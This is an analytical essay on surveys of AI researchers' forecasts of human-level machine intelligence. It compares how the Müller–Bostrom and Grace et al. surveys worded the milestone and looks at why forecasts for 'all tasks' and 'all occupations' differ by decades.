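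The phrase "most human professions" caused the most trouble. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they should perhaps have specified what they meant by "most", and whether they were thinking of most professions or of "the professions most working people do". Suppose a country has a hundred professions, and twenty of them employ two-thirds of its workers. A machine that could do only those twenty would cover the work of most people but just a fifth of the professions. The anonymous respondent who asked about specialized systems also raised the difficulty of deciding where one profession ends and the next begins. If nuclear fission researchers and hundreds of other specialists each count as a separate profession, instead of all counting as "scientist", the target gets much harder to reach even though the work is the same.

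Rolf Pfeifer wasn't sure what "most human professions" meant. He noted that people continually create new professions, and he expected the range of professions to have changed completely by the time anything like HLMI arrived, if it ever did. The definition gives no date for the list of professions. If it means those that exist when the machines arrive, rather than those of 2012, the standard will tend to get harder to meet, because people will move into work that machines can't yet do. "Profession" is also narrower than "job" in ordinary English, so a respondent who took it to mean fields like law, medicine and teaching would have left out most of the manual trades.

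The standard, "at least as well as", concerns only the quality of the work. The notes for an online *Superintelligence Reading Group* on Bostrom's book discuss hypothetical machines that replace almost everyone because they are so much cheaper, though they often do a worse job. Those machines would not meet the poll's definition. One respondent doubted that a machine can always control the quality of its work. It can match the human result in assembling cars, but when it trains people, the outcome also depends on the learners.

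The poll also left unclear what kind of human a machine had to match. One expert wrote to Müller and Bostrom about being unable to tell what a "typical human" is. They persuaded the expert to respond anyway, but that didn't settle the question. The AI researcher Richard Sutton complained that they had apparently assumed "un-augmented human performance". This was a fair objection, because few people work without tools. An accountant with good software is harder to match than one with a pencil, and will be harder still to match in twenty years if the software improves.

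The third question still referred to most professions, but it compared machines with every human instead of a typical one. It asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass "every human in most professions" within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI. (The wording on the form was "any human".) The median answers were 10 percent for 2 years and 75 percent for 30 years. Respondents evidently saw a considerable gap between an ordinary worker and something far better than the best one, and they disagreed about how long machines would take to cross it. For the 30-year period, the median was 90 percent in the AGI group and 50 percent in the TOP100 group.

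### The Turing test and the earlier dates

Müller and Bostrom saw it as a merit of their definition that a machine meeting it could very likely pass "a classic Turing test". This is plausible, because so much professional work consists of talking and writing to people, but it isn't certain, because a machine can do a job well without being able to pass for a person. They made no claim about whether a machine that passed the test would meet their definition, and a program that could chat convincingly might be unable to do most jobs.

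If HLMI implies passing the Turing test, respondents should expect a machine to pass the test no later than HLMI arrives. The available medians only just fit, since the 21 people at AGI-09 gave 2040 for the Turing test and the AGI group of 2012 gave 2040 for HLMI. These were different samples three years apart, so the match may be a coincidence.

The 2011 Winter Intelligence poll asked very similar questions, but comparing the two polls can't show how much the definition mattered, because both the wording and the respondents changed. The AGI group's dates for "most human professions" were earlier at every probability level than the 2011 dates for an undefined "human-level machine intelligence", by 85 years at the 90 percent level. The new wording could account for some of this, since "most" is an easier standard than many people's idea of human level. But the EETN and TOP100 groups read the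 same new wording and gave 2050 for a 50 percent chance, the same year as the 2011 respondents.

### Did the definition come from Nilsson?

The poll's definition resembles Nilsson's employment test, which measured AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do, but the documents don't establish that one came from the other. Müller and Bostrom mentioned Turing's test but listed neither Turing nor Nilsson among their references. They did cite *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, which quotes Nilsson's statement about automating most paid tasks as its "pragmatic goal" and marks the end point of its road map "Human-Level AGI (Nilsson)". However, they cited it only to support a remark about researchers who use the label "artificial general intelligence". The citation shows that they knew of a paper containing an employment criterion, but not that they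 took theirs from it.

Nilsson's reply to Kruel matches the poll's definition more closely than anything in his 2005 article. In the interview, he pointed to his employment test and changed the question to when AI would perform "around 80% of these jobs as well or better than humans perform". He gave 2030, 2050 and 2100 as the years for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. Like the poll's definition, his wording includes a large share of jobs and a standard of quality. Gyrodiot dates Kruel's series to 2011–2013, and the questionnaire is dated September 2012, so the reply may have been public in time to influence it. Bostrom knew of the reply by 2014, because his book reported the same three years as Nilsson's dates for HLMI. He evidently treated 80 percent of jobs and "most human professions" as the same milestone, but the book came after the poll, so this doesn't show where the definition came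 from.

Müller and Bostrom acknowledged borrowing in the form of their poll. They said that they had phrased their questions to allow comparison with earlier ones, and they thanked Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord for help with the questionnaire. They named no source for their definition, and they could easily have arrived at it independently, since people had been judging machines by human jobs since Simon. Even its closest resemblance, to the reply Nilsson gave Kruel, can be explained without borrowing. Nilsson's original test yields a fraction that rises over time, so anyone who wants a single date has to choose a threshold. Nilsson chose 80 percent, while Müller and Bostrom wrote "most" and later wished that they had been more specific.

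## The 2016 survey of published researchers and its stricter definition

Müller and Bostrom named no source for their definition of HLMI, but Grace and colleagues explained theirs. They consulted all previous surveys of AI experts, started from Müller and Bostrom's definition and made it "more demanding". They wanted it to capture the widely discussed ideas of "human-level AI" and "general AI". This is a little odd, because Müller and Bostrom had coined the term HLMI partly to avoid the notion of a human level. Grace and colleagues also made the checkable prediction that, other things being equal, respondents to earlier surveys should have given earlier dates, because those surveys had often used easier definitions.

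### Who answered

Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 authors, and 352 (21 percent) responded in May and June 2016. By contrast, about two-thirds of the answers in the 2012–2013 poll came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organized or hosted.

The questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and Grace and colleagues offered payment for finishing it. They left the survey's content and goals out of the invitation email because they worried that researchers with strong views would be more likely to reply.

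Grace and colleagues also compared respondents with a random sample of 399 people who had not replied, and called the differences small. The non-respondents had been in the field longer (11.1 years on average, against 8.6) and had far more citations (4,528 against 2,741), so "small" understates the citation gap. Among respondents, though, neither citations nor seniority predicted the date they gave for HLMI, so the shortage of senior researchers probably had little effect on the forecasts. A difference in attitude between respondents and non-respondents would be more worrying, and public records can't reveal it.

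The questions grew out of interviews with machine-learning researchers. Grace (2016) writes in *Metasurvey* that the team also received plenty of private feedback, some of it from blog readers. She had hoped to describe the project publicly before it began, when criticism would have been more useful, but the team was too keen to start. As a small check on the wording, the survey showed a random fraction of respondents an optional box for comments on how they had interpreted the question about HLMI. The box appears in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* (ESPAI stands for Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the name on the form).

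### What carried over from the earlier poll

Much of the 2016 questionnaire resembles Müller and Bostrom's. Both surveys asked respondents to assume, in the same words, that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Half of those asked directly in 2016 when HLMI would arrive gave times for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance, as Müller and Bostrom's respondents had. Both surveys also asked respondents to divide 100 percent among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Three of the 2016 survey's five authors worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as Müller and Bostrom did, and all five thanked Bostrom for inspiring the work.

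Grace and colleagues also adapted Müller and Bostrom's follow-up question about superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom had asked about machines that greatly surpass every human "in most professions". Grace and colleagues asked about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", and explained that being vastly cheaper would count as being vastly better. They kept the word "professions" here, although they had dropped it from the definition of HLMI. When they reported the answers, they described the question as one about "all tasks", so they evidently saw little difference between all tasks and all professions.

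### The new definition, clause by clause

Respondents read a three-sentence definition. Under the first sentence, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second excluded any aspect of a task where being human is "intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. The third was "Think feasibility, not adoption." Grace and colleagues printed only the first sentence as the definition in their paper, so people who know the survey from the paper have seen the milestone without the two qualifications that respondents had when they estimated its date.

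| Part | Müller and Bostrom | Grace and colleagues | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work and unit | "most human professions" | "every task" | Much harder |
| Quality | "at least as well as" | "better" | Slightly harder |
| Cost | Not mentioned | "more cheaply" | Harder |
| Comparison human | "a typical human" | "human workers" | Unclear, probably harder |
| Number of systems | "one" | "machines" | Easier |
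| Human help | Not mentioned | "unaided" | Harder, if the old wording allowed help |
| Advantages of being human | Not mentioned | Excluded | Easier |
| Feasibility or adoption | Feasibility, implied by "can" | Feasibility, stated | Little or none |

Grace (2017) wrote in *Some survey results!* that the team changed the definition partly because they feared people had taken the old one to mean "a relatively low level of performance". This fear had some basis, since one of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had wondered whether machines already met the old definition, if systems built for a single profession counted.

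The phrase "every task" avoids the problem with "most", because nobody has to count professions or decide where one ends and the next begins. But the date now depends on the hardest task. If machines could do everything except restore antique clocks, HLMI would not have arrived, even though almost no human workers would still be needed. The definition also leaves the size of a task unspecified. "Run a hospital" and "staple these pages" could both count, and a respondent who thinks mostly of tasks like stapling has an easier milestone in mind.

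A strict reading of "better" causes trouble with tasks that people already do perfectly. A machine could only equal a cashier who always gives the right change. Respondents probably did not read the word so literally. A more realistic difficulty is a machine whose only advantage over people is price, which meets neither team's definition. On a web page about the meaning of "human-level AI", AI Impacts (2014) gives the example of machines that replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply.

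A machine that just met the 2016 definition would surpass people rather than match them. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, had pointed out that an AI's skills may develop at different rates. By the time it gains the last human skill, it will be far beyond people in many of the others, as computers already are in arithmetic. She therefore thought "human-level" was misleading, because it suggests that AI and people would be evenly matched. The 2016 wording fits her argument because it sets a minimum level of performance for every task but no maximum.

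The definition doesn't specify which "human workers" the machine must beat. Grace and colleagues were more exact elsewhere in the survey, where one of the narrower tasks is to fold laundry as well and as fast as "the median human clothing store employee".

The adjective "unaided" applies to the machines and not to the workers, so the comparison may be between a machine alone and a person with every available tool. For example, a diagnostic program might beat any doctor working without it, while a doctor who uses it does slightly better still. The program would count as better than doctors if they had to work without it, but not if they could use it, for as long as they added anything to its results. Sutton had complained that the earlier poll seemed to assume people without such aids, and the 2016 wording doesn't settle the point.

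The plural "machines" made the milestone easier to reach. Bishop had answered "never" because he couldn't see a single machine mastering most professions, and the plural removed that objection. But Grace and colleagues wanted to capture general AI, as opposed to narrow AI, and a large collection of narrow machines would satisfy their definition. Perhaps they thought nobody could cover every task this way, at least not cheaply. Adams and colleagues had made a similar argument for the coffee test, but it is an engineering claim that respondents could accept or reject under the definition.

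A definition that covers every task needs an exception like the one about juries. A machine might weigh evidence better than any juror, but without the exception, a single law barring machines from juries could delay HLMI forever. AI Impacts similarly argues that a definition requiring machines to compete in every job is too strict, since it would matter very little if a few diners insisted on human waiters. (AI Impacts revised the page as late as 2022, so the waiter example may be more recent than the survey.) It is unclear how far the exception extends, though, because when mourners want a human priest, being human may be an incidental advantage or most of the job.

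"Think feasibility, not adoption" makes explicit what "can" already implied in both definitions, that respondents should not wait for hospitals, for example, to buy the machines. Respondents still had to decide whether the machines must have been built, which is one of the open questions on AI Impacts' page. The questionnaire's wording supports both answers. For HLMI, respondents estimated how many years would pass before it was "existing". A narrower task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in under a year, whether or not the lab wanted to. A respondent who expected the knowledge by 2050 and the finished machines by 2060 could defend either date for HLMI.

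### Why machines had to be cheaper

In their paper, Grace and colleagues gave only a brief reason for caring about price: AI would have "profound social consequences" if machines did all tasks more cost-effectively. Grace argued this more fully in her 2015 post, where she wrote that people use "human-level AI" to mean either a machine that replicates human cognitive behaviour at any cost or one that does so at the price of a human. She wrote that the first could plausibly arrive years before the second and should arguably be much less exciting economically, yet people often imagine the two arriving together. The post, written more than a year before the survey, is the most likely origin of the words "more cheaply", although the paper doesn't cite it.

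AI Impacts' page illustrates the distinction with a machine that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year. The machine would be a remarkable achievement, but too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Forecasts about jobs or very fast economic growth therefore depend on when machines can match human work at human prices. So do forecasts of AI speeding up its own development, since a lab gains little from artificial researchers that cost far more than human ones. The expensive machine matters more for other questions AI Impacts mentions, such as how people will react to human-level AI and whether such a system might acquire resources illicitly. The 2016 definition suits the economic questions, but not the question of when such an expensive machine will first appear.

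AI Impacts concluded that nobody could usefully estimate how many years the cost requirement adds, so one can't simply subtract them from the forecasts. It noted that few existing applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggests a short delay, but an early human-level system might be much slower than a person. The delay could also differ from task to task, and the 2016 definition is met only when the last task meets the requirement.

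### Full automation of labor

Grace and colleagues added a second milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), mainly as another way of asking about the same thing. People's answers often depend on how a question is worded, even when its meaning stays the same. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the team asked about "something like human-level AI" in three ways "to reduce noise from unknown framing biases". They asked about HLMI directly, used Hanson's method of asking researchers how far their own subfield had come, and asked about occupations, which Grace and colleagues said emphasized the consequences for employment.

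A respondent who got the occupation questions reached the milestone in four steps:

1. The questionnaire applied the HLMI standard to a single occupation, calling it "fully automatable" once machines could do it without help, to a higher standard than people and for less money. The sentences about juries and feasibility followed, with "occupations" in place of "tasks".
2. The respondent forecast when four present-day occupations would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher.
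3. The respondent named an existing occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, and forecast that one too.
4. Finally, the questionnaire defined FAOL as the point "when all occupations are fully automatable", and asked when it would come. It added that this means machines "could be built to carry out the task" better and more cheaply than people, whatever the occupation.

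The third step is cleverly designed. The date of FAOL depends on the slowest occupation to automate, so anyone estimating it ought to think about which occupation that is, and people asked directly about "all occupations" may not do so. The HLMI questions had no equivalent step, although the date for "every task" also depends on the slowest task.

The wording changes slightly between steps. Steps two and three concern present-day or existing occupations, but step four has only "all occupations", which brings back Pfeifer's worry about professions that nobody has invented yet. AI Impacts describes the last question as covering "all current occupations", so the team presumably meant that. Step four also includes the phrase "could be built", which shows more clearly than anything in the HLMI question that nobody has to have built the machines. It also refers to an entire occupation as "the task",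 another sign that the team used the two words loosely.

FAOL is close to Nilsson's employment test, with the threshold set at 100 percent and a cost condition added. Like Nilsson, Grace and colleagues counted the occupations machines could do, whether or not employers had switched to machines. They did not cite him, and the small change in wording from "most human professions" to "all occupations" is enough to explain the resemblance.

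AI Impacts called the two milestones similar and pointed out that if occupations are a subset of tasks, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) can't come before full automation of labor (FAOL). Respondents nevertheless put FAOL decades later than HLMI.

### Did the stricter definition give later dates?

The prediction that a more demanding definition would lead to later dates seemed at first to have come true. Grace reported that the median respondent gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2057, compared with 2040 in the 2012–2013 poll. AI Impacts had found medians between 2035 and 2050 in all the earlier surveys that asked for the year of a 50 percent chance.

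The figure of 2057 should be 2056, because the median answer was 40 years and respondents gave it in 2016. AI Impacts uses 2056 in its list of surveys. Grace probably added the 40 years to 2017, when she published the result.

The 40-year median also differs from the paper's headline figure of 45 years. Grace and colleagues got that figure by fitting a curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves and finding where the average reached 50 percent. They also included the half of respondents who had given probabilities for fixed years, who tended to expect HLMI later. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years and took plain medians, so the 40-year median is fairer to compare with theirs.

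| Survey and group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013, all four groups | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| 2012–2013, TOP100 only | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| 2016, asked for years | 2031 | 2056 | 2116 |

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording, mainly because the two surveys reached different people. AGI researchers, who tend to give early dates, supplied 42 percent of the answers in 2012–2013. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* examined predictions that individuals had made since 2000 and found a median of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. That 18-year gap is about as large as the one between the two surveys. The figure is rough, because the predictions were spread over at least 12 years and came from people who had chosen to make them, but it shows that a change of sample alone could have moved the median this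 far.

The TOP100 group, made up mostly of technical researchers, is a better match for the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016, and the two groups' waits at the 50 percent level are almost the same. When Müller and Bostrom polled the TOP100 group in 2013, its members gave 2050, a wait of 37 years. In 2016, the median wait was 40 years, for a supposedly much harder milestone. Only 29 people in the TOP100 group had answered, and they had picked calendar years, while the 2016 respondents typed in a number of years. Since people like round numbers, and both 2050 and 40 are round, a difference of three years means very little.

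At the 90 percent level, the 2016 date is 46 years later than the TOP100's. The new definition may well explain some of this gap. Someone could be nearly certain that machines will do most professions by 2070 but much less certain about the hardest tasks, so the word "every" should matter most at the 90 percent level. But the surveys also differed in how they handled people who thought it would never happen. Müller and Bostrom's medians left out anyone who answered "never". AI Impacts' printout of the 2016 questions shows no box for that answer, so a doubter who entered a very large number instead would have pushed the median later.

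Other differences between the surveys could have hidden an effect of the wording. Machine learning had advanced quickly between them, which is why Grace found the later date surprising. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, also thought that advances such as deep learning might have led experts to predict HLMI sooner than in 2012–2013. If those advances did make researchers more optimistic, the stricter definition must have added more years than the table suggests.

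Geography may have had a similar influence. In the averaged curves from the 2016 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74, although both groups had read the same definition. About 30 percent of the 2016 respondents had studied in Asia, while Americans were strongly represented in the TOP100. A more American sample in 2016 would probably have given later dates, increasing the difference from the TOP100.

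Müller and Bostrom had suggested repeating their exact questionnaire after a few years. This would have shown whether opinion had changed, but only if the same kind of people answered. To measure the effect of the definition itself, Grace and colleagues would have had to randomly assign the old wording to some of the 2016 respondents and the new wording to the rest. They did randomly assign other versions of their questions, but they asked nobody when a machine would be able to do "most human professions".

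## Random assignment of wordings: all tasks against all occupations

Grace and colleagues compared two of their own wordings in 2016. They randomly assigned some respondents to estimate when HLMI would arrive and others to estimate when full automation of labor (FAOL) would. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with the same two definitions and the same kind of random split.

Random assignment removes the main problem with comparing the earlier polls, where the people changed along with the question. Both groups came from one population, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the wording. In 2023, respondents asked about tasks gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047. Those asked about occupations gave an even chance of machines being able to do every occupation by 2116, 69 years later.

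### The two random splits

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the two later rounds. In 2022 they wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and 738 took part, a response rate of 17 percent. In 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in any of six venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15 percent. In every round, more than twice as many people answered the question about tasks as the question about occupations.

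A separate random split decided how respondents gave their dates. Half got the fixed-probabilities framing (the years until a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance) and half got the fixed-years framing (the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years). Each person kept the same framing throughout. (For HLMI the longest period was 40 years. This was a typing mistake from 2016, which the team repeated so that the rounds would match.)

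The headline dates combine both framings, with the same curve-fitting and averaging as in the 2016 paper.

| Round | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Answers (HLMI; FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 259; 97 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 461; 202 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 1,714; 774 |

In the 2016 paper, Grace and colleagues gave the time until HLMI as 45 years and the time until FAOL as 122 years, which they rounded to 120 in the abstract. The rounding probably explains why the later paper dates FAOL to 2138 in one place and 2136 in another.

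The forecast years for a 50 percent chance of the two milestones were 77 years apart in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. For a 10 percent chance, they were only 11, 21 and 10 years apart. The choice of wording therefore makes much less difference to the forecast year for a 10 percent chance.

Between 2016 and 2022, the date for all tasks (HLMI) moved one year earlier, while the date for all occupations (FAOL) moved 26 years later. Only 97 people dated FAOL in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so some of the 26-year shift may be noise. The evidence for a change after 2022 is stronger. Both dates moved earlier, HLMI by 13 years and FAOL by 48, and Grace and colleagues found that chance was unlikely to explain either move among the fixed-probabilities respondents. Adding four publication venues made little difference, about a quarter of a year for HLMI and six years for FAOL.

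### The gap in the answers people typed

The gap also appears in the plain medians, so curve-fitting and averaging did not create it. AI Impacts published these medians for the 2016 survey, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) calculates them for the 2023 survey as part of a reanalysis.

| Median answer | HLMI, 2016 | FAOL, 2016 | HLMI, 2023 | FAOL, 2023 |
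|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% | 30% | 2% |

(The 2016 paper's table lists 100 years for FAOL instead of 90.) Among people who gave years, the two milestones were 50 years apart in both rounds, and the expected wait for each was 20 years shorter in the later round.

In 2016, the median chance within 20 years was 10 percent for all tasks and 0.01 percent for all occupations. AI Impacts pointed out that these differ by a factor of a thousand. That is true but a little misleading, since a median of 0.01 percent mostly means that about half the group wrote zero or something very close to it. By 2023 the gap between the medians had grown from 10 percentage points to 28, so the answers were not clearly more consistent, even though the factor had dropped to 15.

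Few people seem to have rejected either milestone outright in 2023. The team recorded "never" as 100 million years, so even one such answer greatly raises an average. Judging by Adamczewski's published averages, about three people in the fixed-probabilities group said that the chance of FAOL would never reach 50 percent, and nobody said this about HLMI. Most people who gave late dates for FAOL still expected it eventually.

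### Asking for a year or for a chance

The fixed-years framing produced later dates in all three rounds. In 2023, respondents who gave years put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The two framings are logically equivalent, because someone who names 2040 as the year when the chance reaches 50 percent should answer "50 percent" when asked about 2040.

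The effect also appears for narrower milestones, such as the automation of retail sales work. Among 2023 respondents in the fixed-years group, the median probability for this milestone by 2043 was 50 percent. But Adamczewski shows that about 85 percent of the fixed-probabilities group gave 2043 or an earlier year as the date by which the probability would reach 50 percent. The team had seen the same pattern when they tested the questions on paid online workers before the 2016 survey.

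Nobody knows which framing gives better forecasts, so the team weights them equally. A framing effect of 17 years is large for a forecast whose combined value is 24 years, but switching from tasks to occupations moved the date four times as far. The shift to earlier dates between rounds also holds despite the framing effect, since even the later of the two 2023 dates, 2057, came before the previous year's combined date of 2060.

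Random assignment also showed that some changes of wording hardly matter. In 2023 the team gave respondents one of three questions about the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad, and the medians were all 5 or 10 percent. They also added an example to a definition of AI safety research for half the respondents, and the answers stayed the same. Since rephrasing a question does not always change these researchers' answers, the gap between HLMI and FAOL needs its own explanation.

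### Why HLMI should not come first

Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, as AI Impacts pointed out, provided that occupations are made up of tasks. The reverse need not hold, because some tasks, such as packing for one's own holiday, belong to no occupation. HLMI therefore guarantees FAOL, while FAOL does not guarantee HLMI. It follows that for any year *t*:

P(FAOL by year *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by year *t*)

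In the 2023 survey, the median probability of arrival within 20 years was 2 percent for FAOL and 30 percent for HLMI, although FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI. No respondent contradicted themselves, since each answered only one of the two questions. But the two groups were random samples of the same researchers, and chance could hardly produce a gap of more than sixty years in three surveys in a row.

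In its preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) calls the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable". The definition of HLMI covers every task, including noticing what needs doing. Someone who pictures tasks only as short, separate chores could expect machines to master all of them long before machines could hold down a job, which also involves noticing what needs doing and dealing with whatever goes wrong. A respondent who left that work out was estimating a date for something easier than HLMI. Many may have done so, and if they did, the HLMI dates are too early for the milestone as written.

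Other answers also put HLMI earlier than some of the work it includes, which is inconsistent. In 2016 the median respondent expected a 50 percent chance of HLMI in 40 years, but a 50 percent chance of automating the single occupation "AI researcher" in 50. In 2023 the combined dates for surgeon and AI researcher both fell after HLMI. The 2023 respondents also put a single task, solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away, and HLMI 24 years away. The difference is small and the mathematical question used a different format, but that question involved no occupations, so the word "occupation" can't fully explain the inconsistency.

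### What might explain the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what explains the gap. The random split shows that the questions caused it, but the questions differed in more than one way. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Before the question about all occupations, the FAOL group alone estimated when four named occupations would be automated, and then did the same for an occupation of their choice that they expected to be among the last. In the preprint, the team also mentions two possible misreadings that they came across while testing the questions. People may include physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. They may also estimate when workplaces will adopt the machines, even though they are told to think about feasibility.

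Disruption to science could explain the direction of the gap, because a war or a collapse in funding would delay FAOL but not a version of HLMI that assumes no such disruption. But it cannot plausibly explain the gap's size. In the 2023 fixed-years group, the average chance within 20 years was 35 percent for HLMI and 12 percent for FAOL. If respondents to both questions held the same views about technology and differed only in whether they allowed for disruption, they would have to think a major setback to science was about 65 percent likely within 20 years. Yet the same sequence of questions, also without the assumption, produced a median chance of 90 percent that retail sales work would be automatable by 2073. People who expected such a setback would be unlikely to be that confident.

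Physical work may explain some of the gap, since a respondent who pictures HLMI as a computer program has left out plumbing and nursing. But the respondents expected machines to be able to do physical work fairly soon. In 2023 they put wiring a new house 17 years away, and folding laundry, assembling Lego and beating the fastest runners in a city race within about ten years, all earlier than HLMI. Surgery is an exception, but it requires medical judgment built up over years as well as steady hands.

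The occupations that respondents named as among the last to be automated support the same conclusion. Computing and mathematics was the largest category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and the arts, sport and media with 39. Skilled trades were not in the top five. These answers were not entirely spontaneous, because respondents had just read the examples "surgeon" and "AI researcher", which belong to two of the five categories.

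Some respondents may have misread the occupation question as asking when machines will replace workers, rather than when they could. This is plausible because "occupation" brings employers and unemployment to mind more readily than "task" does. The misreading would add the time businesses take to buy machines and replace staff. But it should also delay the forecasts for named occupations, and the median respondent in 2016 gave only 10 years for truck drivers and 13.5 for retail salespeople, which is too short to include a lag of several decades. Adoption might be slower in medicine or research, so the misreading could still explain part of the gap between the task and occupation forecasts.

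**Thinking through examples.** This explanation fits the most evidence. The median 2016 respondent gave 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of automating the last occupation, and 50, 90 and 200 years for all occupations. It looks as if people found the hardest job they could think of, dated it, and then gave nearly the same dates for FAOL. The two also moved together after 2022. Among people who gave years, the typical date for the last occupation became 32 years earlier by 2023, AI researcher 22 years earlier and FAOL 38 years earlier, while the date for truck drivers barely changed. (These are averages that leave out the most extreme answers.)

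The HLMI respondents got no such prompt. They may have imagined an impressive machine and estimated when it would arrive, without looking for the one task that would delay it. The Millennium Prize result supports this, since asking about a single hard task produced a later date than asking about every task.

None of this proves that the examples changed anyone's mind. FAOL arrives exactly when the last occupation becomes automatable, so sensible respondents should give similar dates for FAOL and that occupation, whether or not they had just named it. If the examples did have an effect, it is also unclear whether they improved the forecasts. They may have made respondents consider the hardest cases, as the definition requires, or they may have led AI researchers to dwell on their own job, whose difficulties they know better than those of other jobs.

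Asking people how far their own subfield has come, a method borrowed from Hanson, gives a date closer to HLMI than to FAOL. At the rates respondents reported in 2023, the median subfield would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues treat this as a very rough check, because nobody knows how many subfields must succeed before machines can do everything. A subfield is also a general category, and the question doesn't mention any particular job. The result therefore fits the idea that people give earlier dates when they think in broad terms, but it can't show which date is right.

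### One headline date or two

Writers who report one of these dates usually leave out the later one, for FAOL, even though the preprint's abstract gives both dates, one right after the other. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of them gave only the HLMI date and one gave both, though the sample is tiny.

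Adamczewski proposes merging the two sets of answers. The two questions are, in principle, about the same event, and readers will remember a single number whatever the researchers do, so offering two dates lets them choose the one that suits them. In the merged data, with each wording given equal weight, the median expert gives machines a 20 percent chance of being able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50 percent chance by 2073 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

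The date of 2073 reflects both Adamczewski's decision to merge the answers behind the 2047 and 2116 dates and the use of the median of the individual curves, where the survey team had used the mean. The choice between median and mean matters a great deal for FAOL, because for the years 2080 and 2100 one large cluster of respondents puts its chance near zero and another puts it near 100 percent. The doubters' low estimates hold the mean down even at distant dates, so under the team's method the chance of FAOL doesn't reach 80 percent until 2843. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is an improvement, but moderate confidence in the decision to merge.

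Adamczewski admits that a purist could call expert opinion on this subject "undefined or unstable", in which case merging the answers produces a number for something that doesn't exist. Adamczewski replies that science often combines things that are only partly alike, and that the team had always merged the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. The comparison is limited because those two framings ask about the same milestone in the same words and differ only in whether respondents supply the year or the probability, whereas it is disputed whether respondents see HLMI and FAOL as the same milestone. Equal weighting is also a convention, and if the team had written a third definition, the merged date would have changed without any researcher changing their mind.

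Merging corrects the habit of quoting only the early date, but it hides how much the answer depends on how the question is worded, which is arguably the survey's most important result about timing. Giving both dates avoids both problems and fits in one sentence.

Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, defended the survey's methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She explained that each question has fewer answers than the survey has respondents because the team randomly assigns respondents to different questions, not because they skip questions. On average, 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. The team tests new questions by asking people to say aloud what they think the words mean. It found in the early rounds that answers depended on framing, and it deliberately kept every framing.

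Grace also put inconsistency across framings first among the survey's weaknesses, and said that using several framings mitigates it. She is right in that nobody would have known about the gap if the team had asked only about HLMI. But the average of conflicting answers could be closer to the truth than either answer, or further from it than one of them, and there is still no way to tell which.

The results of the 2024 round were "coming soon" when Grace wrote. They have since appeared in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title ends with "sooner than we thought", which fits the direction of the 2023 results. According to Adamczewski, AI Impacts planned to use the new code for later rounds. Comparing 2024 with earlier years therefore requires dates produced by the same method, since a switch from means to medians could move them by decades.

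### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The team could find out what causes the gap by varying one feature at a time.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking through examples | Ask some HLMI respondents to date several tasks first, including one of the last to go; ask some FAOL respondents about all occupations straight away | HLMI moves later, FAOL moves earlier |
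| Disruption to science | Give the assumption to some people in both groups | FAOL moves earlier when the assumption is present |
| Physical work | Tell some people in both groups that physical work counts | HLMI moves later, FAOL hardly moves |
| Adoption | Ask for two dates, when machines could do the work and when employers will use them | The feasibility date for FAOL moves earlier |
| "Task" against "occupation" | Keep everything else the same | The gap remains |

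Varying whether the question says "tasks" or "occupations", whether it gives examples, and whether it includes the disruption assumption produces eight versions. Split evenly, the 2,488 people who in 2023 estimated when HLMI or FAOL would arrive would have given about 310 answers to each version, more than FAOL received in 2022. The notes on physical work and adoption could be shown to smaller groups.

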